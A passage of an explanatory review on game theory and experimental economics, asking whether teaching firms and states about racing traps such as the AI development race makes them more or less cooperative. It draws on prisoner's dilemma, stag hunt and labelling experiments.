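# Does teaching decision makers about racing traps make them cooperate more or less?

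## Social dilemmas, racing traps and two predictions about teaching them

A racing trap is a contest in which each side gains by rushing and cutting safety, although all sides would prefer that everyone held back. Arms races between states are a familiar example. Game theorists, psychologists and economists have studied such situations for decades, but they disagree about what happens when someone explains the trap to the people in it. The explanation might persuade them to hold back, or it might convince them that everyone else is about to rush and that they should too.

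AI has made this a practical question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of rival companies voiced support. The obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. If company leaders and government officials come to see their position as a racing trap, are they more likely to hold back together or to treat rushing as normal?

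### The payoffs of a race

Racing traps are a kind of social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the usual definition of the term, which is a situation where each person gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. To defect is to choose the action that gives the individual more, and to cooperate is to choose the action that is best for the group if everyone chooses it. Residents of Eugene, Oregon, faced a social dilemma during a pollution alert. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each person does better by driving, but they would all do better if they all cycled.

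Let D(m) be a defector's payoff and C(m) a cooperator's payoff when m people cooperate in total. A group of N people faces a social dilemma if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

Competition alone does not meet the second condition. Dawes contrasts two cases of people pursuing their own interests. The herdsmen in Garrett Hardin's essay on the commons ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more animal, while Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the town. Two companies that rushed each other into making better products would be like the butcher and baker. A race becomes a trap when the harm from rushing outweighs the gains.

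Two AI developers who each choose to be careful or to rush can illustrate the general case. The numbers are points, and higher is better.

| | Developer B is careful | Developer B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Developer A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two developers who care only about their own points therefore both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma, in which defecting (here, rushing) earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

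*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. Choosing less safety therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies a similar idea to companies, treating responsible development as a collective action problem that competition between firms could create or worsen.

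### What changes when the 4 becomes a 2

The incentives change if a developer who rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the rushed system may well fail and ruin its maker. A now does better to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better to rush if B rushes (1 against 0). This makes the game a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector.

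The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. In his address *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) writes that, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, what it is rational to do in a stag hunt depends on what you think the other player will do. A small change in circumstances can move people from one kind of game to another. Skyrms (2009) gives an example in *Evolution and the Social Contract*. Two men sit in a rowboat one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Each will row whatever the other does. If they instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so each needs to know that the other will row.

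Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. With the original payoff of 4, being careful earns A 3p points on average and rushing earns 3p + 1. Rushing is better by exactly one point at every value of p, so A rushes even against a rival it trusts completely. With the payoff of 2, being careful still earns 3p but rushing earns p + 1, so being careful is better whenever p is above one half. The only reason to rush in this second game is fear that B will rush, and anything that reduces that fear, such as an inspection, a believable promise or a record of past restraint, can be enough to make A careful.

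The fear that the other player won't cooperate may be hard to calm. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, half a deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing, so a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent sure of the other before joining the hunt. The required confidence falls as the shared prize grows. In the stag hunt between two developers, raising the payoff when both are careful from 3 to 10, with the other payoffs unchanged, lowers it to one in nine.

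One way to turn the 4 into a 2 is to impose a two-point penalty for rushing alone. Repeating the game has a similar effect, as Skyrms shows. Suppose the two developers play the original game repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, and each must pick one of two policies: always rush, or be careful until the other rushes and then rush for good. If both pick the second policy, they expect 7.5 points each. A developer who always rushes against that policy expects only 5.5, because both rush after the first round. But against a rival who always rushes, always rushing is still better, by 2.5 to 1.5. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and the players again need some trust to cooperate.

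Researchers disagree about which game describes the actual AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, is a stag hunt. If the technology is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume, then the winner is in danger too, because it could lose control of the technology or provoke a rival into attacking before it is finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) orders the outcomes in the same way, with mutual restraint best and racing alone second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that the game depends on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. At low estimates both sides race, at higher ones they face a problem of trust, and at the highest each does best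 to pause (between unequal rivals there is also a case where only the leader pauses). Since states act on the danger they perceive, teaching them about it could change which game they think they are in. Teaching them that every race is a prisoner's dilemma could wrongly convince them that racing is always their best choice.

### Larger groups, and people who match what others do

Most of the experiments on larger groups use the public goods game, a social dilemma in which people put money in a common pot, the experimenter multiplies it and everyone shares the result equally. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four people 20 tokens. Each token was worth one token to a player who kept it, but if it went in the pot it was worth 0.4 to each of the four, or 1.6 to the group. Each player ends with 20 if all four keep everything and 32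 if all four give everything. But a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 44, and the three givers get 24 each.

They wanted to know how a person's giving depends on what others give, so they asked every player to fill in a table with the amount they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table then decided the real contribution, so careless answers could cost money. Of the 44 students in Zurich who took part, 22 gave more as the others gave more, and 13 entered zero on every line. Six matched the others up to about half the tokens and then gave less and less, and three fitted none of these descriptions.

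The 22 are conditional cooperators, meaning they cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. All 44 participants had first answered ten questions about the rules correctly, and they played only once, so neither confusion about the rules nor concern for reputation easily explains the pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type, though free riders were also frequent.

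Conditional cooperators matter a good deal for the race because they will be careful if they are sure their rival will be, taking 3 points when they could have had 4. The points form a prisoner's dilemma, but these people play it as a stag hunt. Dawes made a similar point that conscience and social norms can leave people with a dilemma in money but not in what they care about. However, most of the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment gave slightly less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues think this is why cooperation tends to decay when groups play repeatedly, as each round's small shortfall lowers giving in the next. It is unclear whether a board of directors or a ministry would behave like Zurich undergraduates.

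### What a lesson about the trap can contain

"Teaching people about the trap" can mean four quite different things, and a lesson may have any mixture of them:

- It can show the private gain from defecting. Whatever the other developer does, you get a point more by rushing.
- It can show the shared loss. If both rush, each gets 1, and both could have had 3.
- It can predict what the others will do. Your rival will rush.
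- It can show a way out, such as a penalty for rushing alone, or inspections that let each side see that the other is holding back.

Self-gain understanding means grasping the private gain, and group-gain understanding means grasping which choice would be best if everybody made it. A person can have either without the other.

Lessons often present the prediction that others will defect as if it followed from the private gain from defecting. It follows only if the rival has also noticed the gain and cares about nothing else, which was not true of most people in the Zurich experiment. The prediction also has the most uneven effect of any part of the lesson. A free rider would have defected anyway, but a conditional cooperator may switch from cooperating to defecting. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) reports the general finding that a large number of people cooperate if they believe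 others do so as well. Politicians and executives rely on the same prediction when they argue that they must move fast, or may relax precautions, because their rivals will not hold back.

Katzke and Futerman also distinguish two ways out of a race. A commitment changes the payoffs so that a side loses something by breaking its word, while verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Verification can be enough in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that can see its rival being careful still gains by rushing, unless the rival can also see what the developer is doing and will rush in response.

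### Dawes's hypothesis, and the worry about self-interest

Dawes ended his review with a prediction that favours teaching. He proposed that people cooperate in a social dilemma when they have thought about it enough to understand it and have some reason to believe that the others will not defect. He based the first condition on the fact that people can keep only a little in mind at once. The payoffs are the most obvious feature of a dilemma, and they favour defecting. Fairness, conscience and concern for other people favour cooperating but take longer to come to mind. Anything that makes people think harder about the situation should therefore bring to mind reasons to cooperate. He summed up the ingredients of cooperation as "knowledge, morality, and trust".

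Dawes had little evidence for the knowledge part. Groups that could talk the problem over cooperated far more than groups that could not, but talking does several things besides teach. In an experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, high school students gave much more to a common fund than economic theory predicts, and Dawes pointed out that they had had at least three days to think. In an experiment by Harold Kelley and Janusz Grzelak, the players who cooperated more were better at naming the choice that was best for the group. Neither pair of researchers varied what the players understood, so the cooperators may have paid more attention to the group from the start. Dawes called the experiments "lousy simulations" of the large dilemmas that worry people.

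Dawes had more evidence on trust. People who expect others to cooperate might defect more out of greed, because they see a chance to free ride, or cooperate more because they no longer fear being the only one to do so. All three studies that had asked players for their expectations found that those who expected cooperation cooperated more themselves. That could also happen because cooperative people assume that others are like them. The Zurich table avoids this problem because it fixes what the others give, so the player doesn't have to guess. Dawes added that cooperating must not require too much sacrifice, since most people will trade some of their principles for money or survival. This limit matters in any race with high stakes.

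Thirteen years later, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) considered the opposite possibility, that teaching could reduce cooperation. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, they asked whether exposure to the self-interest model, which assumes that people choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, leads people to act on it. Economics majors in their experiment defected more often than other students, though people who already think that way may be more likely to choose economics. They suggested two ways the model could reduce cooperation. Students might come to see a game only in terms of their own payoff. They might also learn to expect defection from their partners, and hardly anyone cooperates with a partner who is certain to defect.

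Frank and colleagues doubt that the model is the whole truth, though an economist could defend teaching it because it is true of the prisoner's dilemma. When people can choose their partners and can tell cooperators from defectors, cooperators will find each other and earn more than defectors, so a student who has learned only to defect may lose money. The *AI race* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests that public figures may similarly make cooperation harder by describing AI as a winner-take-all race.

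Dawes and the Cornell group mostly have different lessons in mind. Dawes assumed that people already see the private gain, so further thought brings in the shared loss and the moral considerations. Frank and colleagues had in mind a course that dwells on the private gain and predicts that others will pursue it. Both could be right, but their predictions conflict for a full and accurate lesson, which sets out all the numbers in the race table at once. In that lesson, Dawes's two conditions, understanding and trust, can conflict, because the explanation that helps a developer understand the race also gives it a reason to distrust its rival. In the stag hunt, a developer who thinks the other is 60 percent likely to be careful expects 1.8 points from being careful and 1.6 from rushing, so it is careful. If the lesson lowers that estimate to 40 percent, the figures become 1.2 and 1.4, and it rushes,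 although neither side's preferences have changed.

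## What game theory predicts when players come to understand their game

Game theorists usually assume that players understand their game and know that the others do too. Such players would learn nothing from a lesson about the race table. Teaching can change what happens only if some players misunderstood the game, or if it changes what they expect of each other. Theorists can work out what follows from any given mistake or expectation, but only observation can show which ones company leaders and officials have.

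### Correcting a mistake

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the race, rushing earns a developer one more point whatever its rival does. Suppose developer A cares only about its own points but misreads the table and thinks that rushing against a careful rival earns 2 instead of 4. A expects its rival to be careful, so it is careful too. When someone points out the mistake, A rushes. If B made the same mistake and is also corrected, both rush, and each earns two points fewer than when both were careful.

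In a stag hunt, a correction can help. Suppose the payoff from rushing alone is 2, but both developers think it is 4 and rush for that reason. Once they learn the true payoff, each will be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. This threshold depends on the payoffs. Let G be what A gains by being careful when B is careful too, and L what A loses by being careful when B rushes (both are 1 point here). If p is again the probability that B is careful, being careful is better for A on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L).

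A lesson can change this threshold as well as p. Suppose A learns that customers would desert a developer that rushed while its rival was careful, so that rushing alone pays only 1. G rises to 2 and the threshold falls to one third. If A also learns that it would go bankrupt if it stayed careful while B rushed, its payoff for that outcome falls from 0 to −2. L rises to 3, and A now needs to be 60 percent sure that B will be careful, which is higher than the threshold before any lessons.

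Some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though they understand it. If everyone understood the game and cared only about money, the size of the payoffs would not affect cooperation, because defecting always pays more. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the payoffs in three experiments with 1,993 participants. People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid a lot more than mutual defection. They seem to have given some weight to the shared gain, and explaining that gain to them might not make them cooperate any less. But confused players might also be attracted by a large payoff, and other experiments suggest that many players are confused.

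### A hundred developers

In a larger group, a lesson can change the behaviour of people who already understood the game. In a group of 100 developers, for example, 20 might always rush. Another 45 might be conditional cooperators, who are careful if they expect at least half of the 100 to be careful. The remaining 35 might be careful by mistake, whatever the others do. That makes 80 careful developers, so the conditional cooperators have no reason to change.

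Now suppose someone explains the game to everybody, and all 35 of the mistaken developers see that rushing has the higher payoff and start to rush. At most 45 careful developers remain, which is less than half, so the conditional cooperators give up too. All 80 developers who had been careful now rush, although only 35 of them had misunderstood the game.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 35 notice how much everyone stands to lose and become conditional cooperators, while the other 15 rush. That leaves 65 conditional cooperators, enough to keep each other careful, though fewer than the original 80.

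| | Always rush | Conditional | Careful by mistake | Careful, if trust holds | Careful, if trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 20 | 45 | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| All 35 become rushers | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 become conditional, 15 rush | 35 | 65 | 0 | 65 | 0 |

Everyone rushing is also a stable outcome after the better lesson. If each of the 65 expects the others to rush, they all rush, and their expectations prove correct. Before the lesson, 35 developers would have stayed careful out of ignorance despite a loss of trust, but even a good lesson removes that protection.

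The outcome can also depend on a few people. If five of the 35 became conditional cooperators and the rest rushed, 50 developers could still keep each other careful. If the lesson instead reached the mistaken developers one at a time and turned each into a rusher, the first 30 would not change anyone else's behavior. The 31st would leave 49 careful, and all the conditional cooperators among them would start rushing. Someone who measured the lesson's effect after 30 people had taken it would badly underestimate the damage.

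All this assumes that developers can see how many others are careful. If they have to guess, conditional cooperators might rush because they think the lesson has persuaded their rivals to rush, even if it has persuaded no one.

### Private lessons and public ones

People's beliefs about what the others were taught therefore matter as much as the lessons themselves. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sending each person a letter can give them all the same information without making it common knowledge, but announcing it to all of them in one room usually makes it common knowledge.

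In the earlier example, two developers are in a stag hunt but believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An adviser explains the true payoffs to A in private. A now wants to be careful if B is, but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B still has the old view and will rush, so A rushes. If the adviser then has the same private talk with B, both understand the game and both may still rush. If the adviser talks to them together, each sees that the other has understood, which can raise p above the threshold. It might not, since each could still worry that the other is worried.

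When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, the public lesson can be what reduces cooperation. Suppose two selfish developers play the original race table 1,000 times, and both know that there will be 1,000 rounds. In the last round, neither has future rounds to consider, so both rush. Since they will rush in the last round anyway, they gain nothing by being careful in round 999, so they rush then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they rush throughout and get 1 point a round instead of 3.

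*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt is enough to stop this. Suppose B thinks there is a small chance that A does not calculate and simply plays tit-for-tat, being careful at first and then copying whatever B did last. A selfish A now has a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player, because if it rushes unprovoked, B will know it is not one, and both will rush from then on. B in turn has a reason to be careful, because A will probably be careful in return. The paper proved that the number of rounds in which anyone rushes has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt and not on the length of the game.

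The formula from Kreps and colleagues gives rough figures for the race table. If B puts the chance of tit-for-tat at 10 percent, nobody rushes until 53 rounds or fewer remain, so the developers are careful in at least 947 of the 1,000 rounds. If B puts it at 1 percent, they are careful in at least 497 rounds. These figures exclude any equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than another equilibrium would. An equilibrium is a pair of plans from which neither player gains by departing alone. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation could last longer.

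Cooperation can last until near the end of the game even if both players know that one of them is selfish, as long as this is not common knowledge. In one of their examples, A is selfish and B almost certainly knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling B, and B plays along because pretending to be fooled brings a higher payoff. The result is the same if A knows that B knows, but B isn't sure of that. An adviser who privately told each player that the other was selfish might therefore change nothing, while saying so to both together could end cooperation from the first round.

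The prediction is weaker when the doubt is about whether the other player is a conditional cooperator. Kreps and colleagues considered players who each see a small chance that the other prefers to return cooperation. Careful play until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium, but constant rushing is another. The careful equilibrium also requires both players to have this doubt.

### Does cooperation in the laboratory depend on doubt?

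The evidence is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well. Participants cooperated more in ten-round games than in single games, and more in early rounds than in late ones.

Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to remove players' doubt about what kind of opponent they faced. Participants played five repeated games in which one player moved first and the other replied. They then played five more against new opponents, and first movers could now see how their opponents had behaved in the earlier games. Participants hadn't known that their records would be shown, so the records reflected how they played when they weren't building a reputation for later. According to the theory, cooperation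 should fall because a selfish player with a revealing record can no longer pass for tit-for-tat, but it rose. First movers became more trusting when they saw a good record, but no less trusting when they saw a bad one.

Cox and colleagues think that players guess how long their opponent will keep reciprocating, and don't reason back from the last round at all. If so, people in long games cooperate partly because they haven't noticed the argument for defecting. Better information about the opponent didn't hurt them, but teaching them to reason backward might.

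That argument works only if both players know which round is last. If another round is always likely enough, two selfish developers who understand the game perfectly can be careful indefinitely, and a lesson gives them no reason to stop. With the payoffs in the race table, any chance above one third is enough, including the 60 percent in the earlier example. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is also possible in games of fixed length if there is even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

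In experiments, the length of the game seems to matter less than theory predicts. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Lisa Bruttel, Werner Güth and Ulrich Kamecke in which cooperation lasted longer when the number of rounds was uncertain, and many players kept cooperating after learning privately how many rounds were left. Another study, by Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace, found no significant difference between games of known and unknown length.

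Nobody knows how many rounds an AI race has, which should make cooperation easier. But describing the race as a sprint to a finish line, after which the winner stays ahead for good, implies that there is a last round. Players who believe this lose one of the main reasons a selfish developer has to hold back.

### When doubt about the other side leads to ruin

In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, doubt about whether the other player is rational helps cooperation because the irrational player is a reciprocator. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that fear an irrational rival who will never stop developing its technology. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Further development by either firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm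 wants to stop if the other does, as in a stag hunt.

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they don't go past a certain level of danger. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If the firms aren't sure that their rivals are rational, the outcome depends on how likely they think it is. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers and an average delay of two units of time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain, if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

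These amounts of trust are small because the illustration makes the technology very dangerous. Still, a lesson that persuaded two sensible firms that their rivals were reckless could destroy both firms, even if the lesson was wrong. Truthfully telling each firm that its rival is rational would help, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Kreps and colleagues, the same information would do harm if it became common knowledge.

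Which of these cases applies depends partly on the level of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and restart. They find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while before releasing a product, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

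Firms might keep racing even if they fully understand the race they are in. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When the market is above a certain size, the firms in the model race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### Knowing who is ahead

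Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an AI race becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and each other's skill, so the result is weaker evidence against teaching than it may seem. In their model, a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and they compare races in which teams know nobody's skill, only their own, or everybody's.

Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own skill, each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point then raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but makes its AI one point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel, so both teams stay fully safe.

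If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team can win only by taking risks, and the best safety level for a team with skill x is x/2. The more skilful team wins. Its skill averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one third. If both teams know both skills, the leader's best safety level equals its lead in skill, up to full safety. Close races are then very dangerous, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 5 in 12, or about 42 percent.

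The order changes if the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. If each team regards the other's success as half as bad as a disaster, and skill runs from 0 to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 56 percent chance of disaster when teams know only their own skill and 42 percent when they know both teams' skill. The risk is still lowest, at zero, when they know neither.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a team with a lower score can sometimes win. They find that public knowledge of skill is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. In the example they plot, the two are equally dangerous when a lead of 0.1, on a skill scale that runs to 1.44, gives a 65 percent chance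 of winning. When luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and it made the United States speed up its satellite programme. They chose these cases to show how the model works, so they are not a test of it.

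In all of these models, the teams know that cutting safety risks a disaster, what each outcome is worth, and that their rivals know these things too. Only their knowledge of who is ahead varies. The models therefore provide no evidence that explaining the trap to a team that hadn't understood it would make it rush. They do suggest that people who teach about the race should be cautious about showing who is winning.

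The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate when the teacher is also a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement was a warning, but other companies could also learn from it how far Anthropic had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. The proof makes rushing look riskier to the rival, but it is also evidence that the laboratory has made progress worth chasing. If that evidence is strong enough, some warnings will make the rival speed up even though it believes the danger is real.

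Laboratories that would lose the most from being chased stay silent more often, so a warning is a weaker sign of progress than it would otherwise be. Ding also finds that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the expected risk, even after counting the rivals that speed up, because otherwise it would not warn. This result can fail if someone pays laboratories to issue warnings.

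## Experiments that change only the name of the game

In many of these models, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, and a speaker can change that expectation without mentioning payoffs, perhaps just by calling the contest a race. Psychologists and economists have tested this by changing a game's label, the name given to the game or its choices, while keeping the rules and payoffs the same. All players get the same explanation of the payoffs, so these experiments test what a word can add to a lesson about the trap, not the effect of the lesson itself.

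### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known of these experiments in *The Name of the Game* (2004), though their results had circulated since the early 1990s. Forty-eight male American students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and the experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some pairs and the Community Game for others. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023), which lists the results of eleven label studies, reports that cooperation in this one was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

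The experimenters also tested whether the name predicts play better than a player's character does. The players' peers had judged beforehand how likely each of them was to cooperate. Those judgments did not predict which students cooperated and which defected.

Mollerstrom's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013) describes two follow-up studies by the same team. In one, 40 Israeli pilot trainees played either the Bursa Game, named after the Hebrew word for the stock exchange, or the Kommuna Game. Those who played the Kommuna Game cooperated more. When asked to predict how trainees would play in the first round, the trainees expected more cooperation in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors expected the same amount in both. In the other study, students who had not played the game also failed to foresee how much the name would matter.

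These experiments are small. Forty-eight students make only 24 pairs, and because partners react to each other, one early defection can reduce cooperation by both for the rest of the seven rounds, so chance could have made the gap look bigger than it is. Selfish players may also cooperate early in a repeated game, as Kreps and colleagues showed, so the name may have changed players' tactics without changing how they felt about their partners.

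Mollerstrom's experiments, published in 2012 with Tore Ellingsen and two other economists, avoid both problems. The first had 448 decision makers, all first-year students in a microeconomics course at two Stockholm colleges. Each played once, for money, with an anonymous partner in another room. Two cooperators got 50 Swedish kronor each (nearly $7) and two defectors got 20 each, while a lone defector got 80 and the partner 5. The instructions called the choices A and B. When both partners chose, 26.4 percent cooperated under the name Stock Market Game and 44.9 percent under the name Community Game. Cooperation was higher in the Community Game at both colleges, at 53 percent against 33 in one and 35 percent against 21 in the other.

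### Expectations or wishes?

A name could have this effect by making people care more about their partner, or by making them expect the partner to cooperate more, which would lead conditional cooperators to cooperate more themselves.

Suppose that a student in Stockholm would feel as bad about exploiting a cooperator as about losing 45 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 80 − 45 = 35 to her, less than the 50 she gets by cooperating. Against a defector, she still does better by defecting, which gets her 20 instead of 5. For her the game is a stag hunt, and she cooperates if she thinks her partner is more than 50 percent likely to do so. A name that raises her estimate from 40 to 60 percent changes her choice without changing her feelings. Alternatively, the name might change her feelings, so that exploiting someone feels as bad as losing 45 kronor in a Community Game but only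 15 in a Stock Market Game. She would then defect in the Stock Market Game even if she were certain her partner would cooperate, because defecting would be worth 80 − 15 = 65 to her, more than the 50 she gets by cooperating.

These two explanations predict different behaviour when players move in turn. A second mover knows what the first mover did and has nothing to guess, so the name can affect her only through her feelings. Mollerstrom ran this version with 272 students and asked each second mover how she would reply to cooperation and to defection. The name made no significant difference to either reply, and the difference after cooperation was close to zero. First movers also cooperated about equally often under both names.

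First movers still had to guess how the second mover would reply, so if the word "Community" had persuaded them that students in general were kinder, more of them should have cooperated. Mollerstrom concludes that names work as coordination devices. When two conditional cooperators must choose at the same moment, a name that both have heard gives each a reason to expect cooperation, but they don't need the name if one moves first and the other can see her choice.

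Mollerstrom also tried a version in which only one of the two partners made a choice. A computer chose for the other partner, who knew nothing about the game. It cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. The gap between the names disappeared, with 26.8 percent cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 percent in the Community Game. This result does not fit neatly with the theory that names work through expectations, because a student who expects cooperation in the Community Game should expect it equally from a computer that copies that game's players. Mollerstrom prefers the explanation that people want to be kind to those who would be kind to them, and a computer's choice doesn't show whether the partner would be.

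People might also cooperate in a Community Game because they want to look good. To test this, Mollerstrom ran the one-sided game again with 137 new decision makers, and this time the passive partner saw both the name of the game and the choice. The name still had no effect.

The result from the version with turns is tentative. If the 272 students divided evenly, only 68 second movers played under each name. By a rough calculation, an experiment of that size would miss a gap as large as the one at the second college (21 against 35 percent) about half the time. All the students attended that college, and they played in September 2009, when, as Mollerstrom notes, public anger at bankers may have made students less willing to behave selfishly in something called a stock market. She would like to see one experiment that directly compares play in turns with simultaneous play. Still, Toshio Yamagishi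 and Toko Kiyonari found a similar pattern without varying the game's name. Their participants favoured members of their own group more when both partners chose at once than when they moved in turn.

The dictator game is another check, because one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the divider doesn't have to predict what the other will do. Mollerstrom reports that the Community and Stock Market names made no difference in this game. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner’s dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared wordings that present the same choice as giving or as taking. The wording changed what people did and expected in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game.

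But wording can affect choices even when expectations don't. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments (7,262 decisions) on dictator games in which the dictator takes money from the other person instead of giving it. The other person ended up with 35.5 percent of the money when dictators took and 27.5 percent when they gave. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review, attributes such effects to what people think is socially appropriate. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, found that morally loaded words also change choices in a version of the dictator game. So the name of a game seems to affect choices mostly through expectations, while a word for the act itself can change what people think is right.

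### Naming the choices

Wording matters for teaching because game theory has its own names for the choices. A lecturer explaining the prisoner's dilemma calls them "cooperate" and "defect", while most experimenters call them A and B to avoid influencing players. In *Speaking the Same Language*, Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007) gave players the researchers' own terms for the game, the choices and the outcomes. These players cooperated significantly more than players who saw no such terms, and words such as "trust", "cooperate" and "defect" raised cooperation further. Most players said afterwards that they had paid no attention to the labels.

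By contrast, in 1972 Diane Mack and George Knight found that people cooperated less when the choices were named "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labeled only with letters. They thought the names helped players understand the payoffs and see that defecting paid more. The word "compete" may also have mattered, since people are supposed to compete in a game, whereas "defect" sounds like a betrayal. If so, a lesson that presents rushing as competing might make it seem more acceptable.

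Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, used blunter words. Their participants chose either between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or between A and B, and played one round with each of 20 partners. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. After each round participants could spend up to 9 cents of their own money to punish the partner, who lost 10 cents for every cent they spent. The partners were a computer program that cooperated half the time, but participants learned this only at the end.

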